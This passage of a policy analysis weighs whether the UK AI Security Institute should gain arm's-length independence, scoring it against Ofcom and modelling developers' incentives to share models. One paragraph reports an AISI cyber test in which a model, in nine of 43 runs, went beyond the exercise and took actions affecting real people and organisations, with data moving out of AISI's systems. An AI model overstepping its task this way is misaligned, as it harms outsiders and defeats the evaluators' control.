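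Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no regulatory powers, so its standards had never legally limited anyone. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, also thought the change was real, but regretted what he saw as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more favourable and said the core mission would continue under a new name.

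The tests for cyber attacks and weapons, which both governments cared about most, survived in both countries, but ministers changed other things about the institutes. In 2026 the American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matched an executive order in which Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order.

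A statute would have made such changes harder, though how much harder would have depended on its wording. In 2011 Parliament gave Ofcom a duty to secure a universal postal service, and Ofcom has to report on it every year. A minister could not cancel that duty by letter. If an act had listed societal harms among AISI's subjects, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to remove them. But an act might instead have required AISI to study "the risks of advanced AI" and left the choice of risks to a board. The minister would then have had to persuade the board, though ministers would probably have appointed most of its members. Broad wording has advantages in a field where the important risks change within a year or two.

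### Publication, staff and abolition

A unit publishes as part of its department, so ministers can delay a report or stop it. The American centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why its reports on AI systems had stopped, and by November the White House had not answered the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone suppressed a particular finding, but outsiders can't rule it out.

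Ofcom must write an annual report, and the secretary of state must put it before both Houses of Parliament. The minister can require extra information in the report but has no power under the act to withhold it. A similar duty for an AI safety institute would cover its annual report but not its test results, so a right to publish evaluations without a minister's permission would be more valuable. The institute would still be bound by any confidentiality terms it had agreed with developers to get access.

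Ministers can also control a unit through its staff, who are civil servants the government can transfer. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the American centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the arrangement expected it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

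Ofcom hires its own staff on terms that it sets. They are not servants of the Crown, and a minister can't reassign them. Ministers still approve Ofcom's chief executive and set its non-executives' pay. Government pay policy binds many other arm's-length bodies. A body that can't recruit its own experts has to rely on someone else's, and the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) describes how a regulator attracts, keeps and motivates staff as "a key determinant" of whether it can act independently.

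The last means of control is abolition. A prime minister can close a unit, or its whole department, by announcement, as Burnham did with DSIT, but ending a statutory body takes legislation. The Independent Television Commission, which oversaw commercial television before Ofcom, was established under an act of 1990. Parliament repealed the relevant part with effect from 29 December 2003. Under *The Office of Communications Act 2002 (Commencement No. 3)* (2003), the commission continued only as a shell, with a chair appointed by the minister, until a further order abolished it. The process was slow and public, but a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can abolish almost any public body if it is willing to spend the time.

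### Promises that outlast an election

The standard explanation for why politicians give up this much control is that doing so makes their promises believable. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, traces the idea to a 1977 article by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government announces a policy and later finds a good reason to change it, perhaps because conditions are different or another party has won an election. People who expect this will not rely on the announcement, so the policy fails even if the government was sincere.

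Suppose a government opens its telephone market to competition. It wants private investors to build new networks, and promises to treat them as fairly as the old state monopoly. The investors need many years to recover their money, and a future minister might favour the monopoly, so they don't invest. They have more reason to believe the promise if the government gives the decisions to an agency whose head's job does not depend on the next election.

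The argument applies only where a government needs cooperation that it can't compel, as AISI does from developers. The relevant promise would be that the institute will use what it learns for testing and research, whoever is in office. Gilardi (2005) also considers political uncertainty as a motive. A government that expects to lose power may protect its policy by making it hard for its successor to change.

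As Gilardi notes, one legislature cannot bind the next, so a later majority can repeal the act that makes an agency independent. Delegation therefore doesn't remove the credibility problem, but it does make changing course harder, because the new government has to find parliamentary time, defend the change in public and perhaps win over its own members.

Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how European governments have politicised agencies after creating them and taken back powers they had delegated.

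Gilardi tested the theory on 33 regulators in seven countries, counting a ministry as the regulator where no agency existed. As the theory predicts, formal independence was higher in economic regulation. It was also lower in countries with more veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement is needed to change policy. He took this to mean that veto players substitute for independent agencies, because governments need not delegate to be believed where policy is already hard to change. Some researchers on central banks argue the opposite, that delegation is only convincing where veto players make it hard to reverse. If both are right, a British government with a large majority, which faces few veto players, has the most reason to create independent bodies but would also find it hardest to make their independence credible.

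There is also little direct evidence that formal independence changes how outsiders behave. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports an analysis of national competition authorities that found no "credibility effect" on foreign investment or inflation. Both outcomes depend on so many other things that a small effect would be hard to detect. The article also suggests that only independence in practice may matter, and legal rules are a poor measure of that.

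### Gilardi's index

To compare regulators at all, Gilardi needed a number for each. His index covers only formal independence, the protection that a body's legal rules give it. It has 21 items in five dimensions:

- the status of the agency's head (six items)
- the status of its management board (six items)
- its relationship with government and parliament (four items)
- its financial and organisational autonomy (four items)
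- its regulatory competencies, meaning who has the power to regulate the sector (one item)

Each item has a score between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more independence. A head with a term of over eight years scores 1.00, for example, one with a five-year term scores 0.60, and one with no fixed term scores 0.00. Gilardi averages the items in each dimension, then averages the five results:

Index = (head + board + relationship + autonomy + competencies) ÷ 5

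Oftel, which regulated British telecoms before Ofcom, scored 0.74, and the Food Standards Agency scored 0.41. Gilardi assigned 0.00 where a ministry did the regulating itself.

Gilardi weights the dimensions equally, so a question counts for more when its dimension has fewer questions. The single question about competencies accounts for a fifth of the total score, six times as much as any question about the head. He admits that any weighting is arbitrary and says he chose the simplest.

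Hanretty and Koop object to this, and to two other features. The index ranks some answers without much justification, and it treats the steps between answers as exact distances. They instead used a statistical model that estimates how well each item separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. They dropped four items because they performed so badly: exclusive competence, reporting duties to the legislature, who appoints the head, and who appoints the board. In their earlier article on the method, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, they criticise other indices for assuming that more powerful agencies are more independent. An index that counts powers would give AISI a lower score for not being a regulator, which is a separate question from independence.

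### AISI and Ofcom on the same scale

Gilardi's items can show where AISI and Ofcom differ. The comparison below leaves out competencies, the management board (AISI has no statutory board) and the item on who can overturn an agency's decisions, since AISI makes no binding ones. It treats Ofcom's chair and AISI's directors as the agency heads. The scores are the author's own, based on the 2002 act for Ofcom and on AISI being a unit without a statute.

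| Item | AISI | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Head: term of office | 0.00 (no fixed term) | 0.20 (minister decides the length) |
| Head: who appoints | 0.00 (government) | 0.00 (one minister) |
| Head: dismissal | 0.33 (no specific rules) | 0.67 (only for reasons unrelated to policy) |
| Head: other government posts | 0.00 (no specific rule) | 0.00 (no specific rule) |
| Head: renewal | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.00 (no limit) |
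| Head: independence a condition of appointment | 0.00 (no) | 1.00 (minister must check for conflicts of interest) |
| Average for the head | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Relationship: independence formally stated | 0.00 (no) | 0.00 (separate from the Crown, but not called independent) |
| Relationship: obligations to government | 0.00 (fully accountable) | 0.67 (annual report, no approval needed) |
| Relationship: obligations to Parliament | 0.00 (fully accountable, through the minister) | 0.67 (annual report, no approval needed) |
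| Average for the relationship | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Autonomy: source of budget | 0.00 (government) | 0.50 (fees and possible grants) |
| Autonomy: control of budget | 0.00 (government) | 0.67 (public auditor) |
| Autonomy: internal organisation | 0.00 (government) | 0.50 (Ofcom and minister) |
| Autonomy: personnel policy | 0.00 (government) | 1.00 (Ofcom) |
| Average for autonomy | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Average of the three dimensions | 0.02 | 0.48 |

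These totals are not comparable with Oftel's 0.74, which used the full index. They also depend on judgement. Checking a chair for conflicts of interest is arguably not the same as requiring independence, and without credit for that check Ofcom's total falls to 0.42. Counting separation from the Crown as a formal statement of independence would raise it to 0.59. Treating the chief executive as Ofcom's head would make little difference. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated AISI and five other AI oversight arrangements on different criteria, and similarly warned that another analyst could reasonably rate borderline cases differently.

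AISI gets its only points for having no specific rules on dismissal. Gilardi gives 0.33 for this but 0.00 where the rules leave dismissal to the appointer's discretion, even though a minister may be just as free to dismiss someone in either case.

Ofcom's advantage is largest in money and staff, and smallest in the rules for its head and board. In Hanretty and Koop's model, those rules best separated independent agencies from others: whether the head and board have fixed terms, whether they can hold other government posts, and whether a government can renew their appointments. The source of the budget and control of personnel policy hardly separated them, so Ofcom's advantage in those areas is little evidence of independence from ministers. Personnel policy still matters a great deal for the claim that arm's-length status would help AISI to hire.

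An act for AISI could therefore score higher for independence than Ofcom's act with only a small change. If Ofcom's chair served a single six-year term that no minister could renew, Ofcom's total would rise from 0.48 to 0.56. The minister would still choose the chair, but could no longer use a second term as a reward.

### Formal and actual independence

Whether such rules work in practice is a separate question, and researchers have given different answers.

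Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives. They could not observe political interference directly, so they combined two indirect measures. The first was the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. The second was turnover, which is one divided by chief executives' average tenure in years. An agency is probably less independent if its heads leave often, especially soon after a change of government.

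Agencies with more formal independence had more actual independence, after adjusting for differences between countries. The effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.2 on a scale whose standard deviation was 0.82. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. The link between formal and actual independence is also somewhat fragile, because their simple correlation was only 0.03 and the link appears only once the model includes the other factors. It also fell just short of statistical significance when the analysis used nine or twelve months instead of six.

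Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, examined fewer agencies in more depth, assessing how independent 16 Western European regulators were from both politicians and the companies they regulated. His evidence on independence from politicians included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how frequent contacts were, whether appointments were partisan and how much outsiders influenced regulation. He then used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership in a category, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The age of the agency, the number of veto players and membership of European networks of regulators mattered more.

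Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, plot regulators' formal independence against their independence from politicians in practice. Regulators with more formal independence tend to have more in practice, but formal rules account for only 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator had more independence in practice than on paper, and Sweden's had less.

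The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Gilardi and Maggetti's slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so their 16 cases are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Hanretty and Koop's larger sample can detect a modest effect that a small sample would miss, but their measure is cruder, since a chief executive who always obeys ministers may also keep the job for years. The best reading is that formal rules help somewhat, but a country's habits and institutions matter more.

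These findings should be applied to AISI with care, because all the agencies studied are regulators. Ministers have an obvious reason to interfere when a regulator can fine a company or set a price. With a body that only tests and advises, they would be more likely to interfere in what it studies and publishes, which neither study measured directly. Turnover among leaders is still a useful measure for such a body. Even in the agency with the fastest turnover in Hanretty and Koop's sample, chief executives stayed for more than 16 months on average, far longer than either of the two directors the American centre lost in 2026.

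Some of the findings favour Britain, where the rule of law is strong, so ministers would probably respect the limits an act put on them. AISI is young, which counts against it if Maggetti is right that agencies gain independence as they get older.

Studies that compare regulators only with each other also do not cover the change at issue for AISI, from a unit in a department to a separate body. Hanretty and Koop cite a closer study, in which Egeberg and Trondal (2009) found that officials in Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than officials in ministries did. The political importance of the subject also made a difference, which is relevant to AISI because few subjects are now more politically important than AI.

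A public body that is independent of ministers may not be independent of companies. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher found that European regulators were well insulated from politicians, judged by party ties and length of tenure, but the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. Those regulators at least had legal powers over the companies, whereas AISI has none.

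## Why developers share models and information with an institute

Developers have voluntarily shared a lot with AISI while it has been an ordinary government unit. Arm's-length status would lead them to share more only if they are withholding something because the institute is close to ministers, and would share it once that closeness ended.

### What developers hand over

The most basic thing a developer can share is early access to a model. It can provide this over the internet, much as it does for paying customers, so the institute can test the model without holding its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy it.

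Testers learn more from a version of the model with its safeguards off. If the safeguards are on and the model refuses to help with a cyber attack, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to help or only prevented from helping. This matters because someone else may later find a way past the safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute runs cyber tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet.

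AISI wrote that report because a test went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, and the institute published the report a week later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, and notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A developer deciding whether to share a model without those safeguards has good reason to ask how well the institute can contain it, which depends little on whether the institute's directors report to a minister.

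Developers also share knowledge. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to exchange technical information with AISI about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that covers sharing data and ideas and publishing jointly. One of its first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A developer's own test results would fit under either agreement.

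AISI can't demand reports of incidents, such as a security breach or an agent that ignored its instructions. In October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

### What the agreements promise

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* in December 2025. It runs for 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. The company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not specify how long before release the access should begin, whether the models' safeguards will be off, or what AISI may publish. DSIT had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2025.

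The promise of access is one sentence in a much wider deal. Google DeepMind also offered help with AI in public services, a possible version of Gemini for government departments, and priority access to its scientific tools for British researchers. Under the memorandum, taking part should neither help nor harm the company's bids for government contracts. Even so, a company that wants good relations with a large potential customer has an extra reason to be generous to that customer's testing institute, and an arm's-length AISI negotiating for itself would have less to offer.

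An arm's-length institute could sign agreements in its own name. The British party to the memorandum is the secretary of state "acting on behalf of the Crown", and that minister's department no longer existed seven months later. Another minister can presumably take over a non-binding agreement, so the advantage is modest.

American agreements are also voluntary. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-deployment evaluations and other research. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these continued on updated terms. In June Trump ordered the creation of a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release.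 According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order ruled out making this a licensing regime. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

By then it was less clear that cooperation was voluntary. Also in June, the Department of Commerce used export controls against Anthropic, which withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). In July the government was reportedly approving which organisations could join the two companies' restricted-access programmes, although the White House still called participation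 voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The developers' continued cooperation with CAISI is therefore poor evidence that they trust it, because they would have strong reasons to cooperate even if they didn't.

### A rule for when sharing pays

A developer's choice can be written as a simple inequality. It shares a model when

T + R + G + A > pL + qE + rP

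The gains on the left are free expert testing (T), a better reputation (R), the government's goodwill (G) and a lower chance of legislation (A). The losses on the right are L if the information leaks, E if a regulator uses it for enforcement, and P if someone uses it for political ends. The developer multiplies each loss by its probability (p, q or r).

Political use could mean that a minister quotes an embarrassing result in an argument with the company, or that a government finds fault with a company it already dislikes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes the second worry in the United States, where the government became more interested in reviewing models soon after a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. This raised concerns that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies.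 It doesn't show that developers fear the same from British ministers.

The table applies the rule to one model, using invented amounts in millions of pounds. They are based on the assumption that arm's-length status makes political use less likely, makes a good test result more convincing to outsiders, and earns the developer less goodwill from ministers.

| Term | Unit in a department | Arm's-length body |
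|---|---|---|
| Free expert testing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reputation | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Government goodwill | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower chance of legislation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total gains** | **9.0** | **9.0** |
| Leak | 1% × 400 = 4.0 | 1% × 400 = 4.0 |
| Use in enforcement | 2% × 50 = 1.0 | 2% × 50 = 1.0 |
| Political use | 5% × 60 = 3.0 | 2% × 60 = 1.2 |
| **Total expected costs** | **8.0** | **6.2** |
| **Gains minus costs** | **1.0** | **2.8** |

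This developer shares with either body. The change of status matters only to a developer that is close to refusing. If this developer became more worried about leaks and nothing else changed, it would stop sharing with the departmental unit once it put the chance of a leak above 1.25%, but would keep sharing with the arm's-length body up to 1.7%.

Cutting the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5% would save £2 million, slightly more than the £1.8 million that the change of status saves. With these numbers, a government could do as much for sharing by improving the institute's computer security as by making it independent. Other numbers would change the comparison, but independence has little direct effect on leaks and doesn't determine the chance of legislation. Enforcement depends mainly on whether the institute is a regulator or passes its findings to one, and many people expect developers to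 tell regulators less. The value of the testing depends on the staff, so independence could affect it indirectly if it helped with hiring.

The leading developers were already giving AISI most of their new models before release. With these developers, any benefit from arm's-length status would have to be deeper access, such as to internal test results or versions without safeguards. Nobody has published evidence of how much these companies withhold from AISI for political reasons.

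### Freedom of information and confidentiality

A company that gives documents to a British public body has to consider that a journalist or a rival may ask to see them, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information that a public authority holds. The act covers government departments, and therefore AISI, which is part of one. It also covers most arm's-length bodies, including Ofcom, because a schedule to the act lists them.

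Parliament can exempt a body from the Freedom of Information Act, as it did in 2022 when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research. It could also exempt AISI, but that would be a separate decision from making the institute independent, and would probably make outsiders more suspicious of it.

For a body that the act does cover, exemptions protect most of what a developer would worry about. Section 41 exempts information that the body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence they could sue over. Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial harm, and section 24 covers national security, but for both the body must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. All three apply to departments and arm's-length bodies alike. Section 41 is harder to apply to AISI's own test results, because AISI produces them and so can't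 easily claim to have obtained them from the developer. It would probably have to rely on sections 24 and 43.

Becoming a non-departmental public body would slightly weaken AISI's ability to withhold information under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 35 exempts information about the making of government policy, but among UK-level bodies only departments can use it. Others must use section 36, which first requires a designated senior person to give a reasonable opinion that disclosure would be harmful. Ministers can also veto an order to disclose, but only for departments and other bodies they have designated. These differences hardly matter for a model's technical details, but they might matter for a frank note to a minister about a company.

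The US Freedom of Information Act also covers both cabinet departments and independent agencies, with the same exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Freedom of information exemptions allow a body to refuse requests, but stopping its staff from passing information on requires a duty of confidence. Ofcom's staff have a strict one. Under section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, with some exceptions, anyone who discloses information about a business that Ofcom obtained with its legal powers can go to prison for up to two years. The Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law bans from disclosure, so nobody can obtain this information by request. A similar ban for AISI would need broader wording, because developers give it information voluntarily.

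Parliament could impose a duty of confidentiality on a unit in a ministry just as easily as on an arm's-length body. Staff of the Department for Work and Pensions already commit an offence if they disclose a benefit claimant's personal information without lawful authority. Making an institute arm's-length therefore doesn't by itself protect developers' secrets.

Arm's-length status could put a legal boundary between the institute and the minister. When AISI briefs ministers today, the information stays within the government. If AISI were a non-departmental public body, it would be disclosing that information to a separate legal person, and its agreement with the developer could forbid this. The government could agree to the same restriction now, but the developer would have to trust ministers to restrain themselves. This is probably the best legal argument that developers would share more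 with an arm's-length AISI, though an act of Parliament could easily undermine it by letting ministers demand information from the institute.

### How AISI lost access to new models

The events of September and October 2026 tested a different part of the relationship, but they had a precedent in June, when export controls blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that one source saw "zero chance" of special treatment and that officials hinted any relaxation would apply to every country. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

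On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, and gave access only to approved American organisations. AISI did not test the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which came out the same week.

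The Financial Times broke the story about a week after the launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British concern that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

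On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The models at issue, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released two days before the Politico report.

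The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra fits this policy only if the Americans had finished with Astra first.

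It isn't clear how much of the decision on Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own. The company declined to comment to Politico, and no report establishes when the White House first made its request. In its September announcement, Anthropic pointed to the US government, which is a simpler explanation than a grievance over AISI's account of the Mythos 5 incident, published four weeks before the launch. There is no evidence of such a grievance, and in October Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident alongside a further report from AISI.

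On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. The next day, Narayan said that AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). He was also preparing to say in a speech that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

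Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption, which matches the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1. Approved American users had had access to the model for 40 days by 11 October, so AISI had lost any chance to test it before release. The reversal also permitted developers to share but didn't oblige them to.

### Would an arm's-length AISI have kept its access?

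The White House objected to American companies giving new models to a foreign government's testers before the US government's own testers had finished. Arm's-length status would probably not have removed that objection, because a British non-departmental public body would still have been foreign, and Americans would have seen it as part of the British state.

The request added a cost to the right-hand side of the sharing rule because the developer might anger its own government. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of new export restrictions that would cost it £100 million. This adds £10 million to the expected costs. The developer in the table would then expect to lose £9 million by sharing with the departmental unit, instead of gaining £1 million, and to lose £7.2 million by sharing with the arm's-length body, instead of gaining £2.8 million, so it would withhold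 the model from both. The real cost might have been much higher, since Washington had used such restrictions against Anthropic three months earlier.

Burnham had told the UN that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common safety standards, while Trump preferred to let developers largely police themselves. If the White House saw AISI as part of Burnham's campaign, it might have wanted to keep models from it, and an independent institute might have seemed less threatening. But no official gave AISI's link to the campaign as a reason, and the administration restored access just as Narayan was preparing to call for tougher rules.

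Closeness to ministers may have helped AISI to recover. Narayan attends Cabinet and was responsible for the institute, so he had the standing and a reason to lobby for it. The minister sponsoring an arm's-length AISI could have done the same, though perhaps with less urgency. It's hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved, because American policy was changing anyway. The White House task force had announced its demand for incident reports two days before The Telegraph's story. In June, even a prime minister's lobbying had looked close to failure.

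A British law requiring access would have helped more than independence, but might not have been enough. Anthropic could have cited the law in Washington as a reason to share the model. If the White House had still insisted that it not do so, the company would have had to choose which government to obey, though it could have avoided the choice by not offering the model in Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri respond to the episode by proposing work for AISI that doesn't depend on pre-release access. They want it to support British companies that check AI systems, and to do more research on international problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They think it could be an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. AISI already has this kind of neutrality because it is British, whatever its relationship with ministers.

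### Compulsory access in the EU

The EU relies less on developers' goodwill. Under article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without being asked.

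Under article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The risk of a fine may lead a developer to comply even if it gains nothing from sharing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but four months is too short to show whether it gets better information by compulsion than AISI gets by consent.

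Compulsory access also has limits. A developer's duties apply to models it places on the EU market, so the Commission would struggle to reach a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. A developer could also delay a European release to avoid scrutiny. And a company can comply with a demand by answering only the question the Commission asked, whereas AISI's researchers can discuss an odd result with the engineers who built the model.

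The AI Office does this work from inside the Commission, so a tester can have a legal right of access without arm's-length status.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave unusually deep access to assessors outside government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six people from METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, would have access much like that of the company's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

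OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They write and publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This gives some support to the idea that developers share more with assessors who don't answer to ministers. METR can't propose a bill, and nobody can send it a freedom of information request. If developers were holding back from AISI because they feared political use of what they shared, one would expect them to give organisations like METR more.

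But other differences could explain the access equally well. The companies chose these assessors and kept some control over what the public would learn by agreeing the scope and the redactions. After months of incidents involving their agents, they were also under pressure to show that someone was watching them. Nationality may also have played a part, since the White House objects to foreign testers but not to METR. It can't be the whole explanation, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri list Apollo Research among the firms that grew up around AISI in Britain.

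An arm's-length AISI would be as independent of ministers as METR is, but it would still be a state body, publicly funded and probably subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Both it and the present AISI could ask for employee-like access on the same terms as METR. Either body would need to take care over the publication terms. Although trade secrets can be redacted without hiding the main finding, a delay can hold back a warning until the model is in wide use. AISI published its report on Mythos 5 a week after its security team noticed the problem. An assessor might have taken longer if the developer hosting it could ask for more time.

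## Keeping the testing body apart from the regulator

METR can embarrass Anthropic with a critical report, but neither METR nor AISI can fine the company or stop it from releasing a model. Some people think this lack of power is why developers talk to such bodies, while others think it leaves the public dependent on the companies' goodwill. The disagreement affects the case for arm's-length status, because a government that writes binding rules for developers has to decide who enforces them and how close the enforcer should be to AISI.

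### The argument for a tester without powers

The Tony Blair Institute gives only a very brief version of its argument that AISI would lose developers' trust by becoming a regulator. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- An institute needs some things that are hard to obtain by legal demand, such as an engineer's explanation of an odd test result, because it has to know what to ask for.
- A developer that volunteers a weakness takes a risk, since whoever hears about it may use it against the company.
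- The risk is greater if the listener can impose penalties.
- Developers will therefore tell a regulator little more than the law requires.
- The knowledge lost in this way is worth more than the power gained.
- Some other body can enforce the rules without causing the same loss.

The claims about developers' caution are plausible, and a fairly small risk of enforcement could be enough to stop them sharing models. In the invented example, where enforcement would cost the developer £50 million, it stops sharing its model with a departmental unit once the chance of enforcement rises from 2% to more than 4%. But the paper contains no evidence of how strongly real developers would react. Its contributors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and senior policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. They know better than most people how their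 companies would treat a regulator, but those companies may also prefer not to have one.

Whether the lost knowledge is worth more than the power depends partly on the state of the science. In 2024 the paper argued that standards for safe development had yet to emerge, so a regulator would have had little to enforce. It also argued that penalties might not achieve much, because fines have a limited effect on companies' behaviour and Britain would struggle to block a model's release worldwide. The first argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real systems and the EU has begun to enforce its own rules. The doubt about penalties still applies, since the leading developers are mostly American.

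The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that someone else can enforce the rules without making developers more guarded. The paper proposed that AISI monitor developers' compliance and report on it publicly. Existing regulators would handle most enforcement, and in the meantime ministers could impose penalties "based on evidence provided by AISI", with safeguards against politicisation. A developer that knows AISI's evidence can lead to a penalty has almost as much reason to be careful as if AISI imposed it. To protect candour, the law would have to restrict what AISI could pass on or what the enforcer could do with it. The paper's proposed protection for trade secrets would not do this.

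There is also some doubt whether existing regulators could do the job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates them.

### When a developer says no

The main objection to relying on goodwill is that it may fail in the cases that matter most. A developer has the strongest reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result or is rushing to release before a rival. An institute could therefore test dozens of models and still miss a dangerous one. According to Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models in collaboration with companies. That is a good record, but the total doesn't measure how many models developers withheld.

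In 2024 the Commons science committee was worried by suggestions that AISI could not get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused and report its reason. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested.

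An arm's-length AISI with its own right to publish could answer that question without asking a minister. Naming companies that refuse is about the strongest sanction available to a body without legal powers, and it would take very few resources. But if the Tony Blair Institute is right about how developers react to punishment, some would become warier of an institute that named companies.

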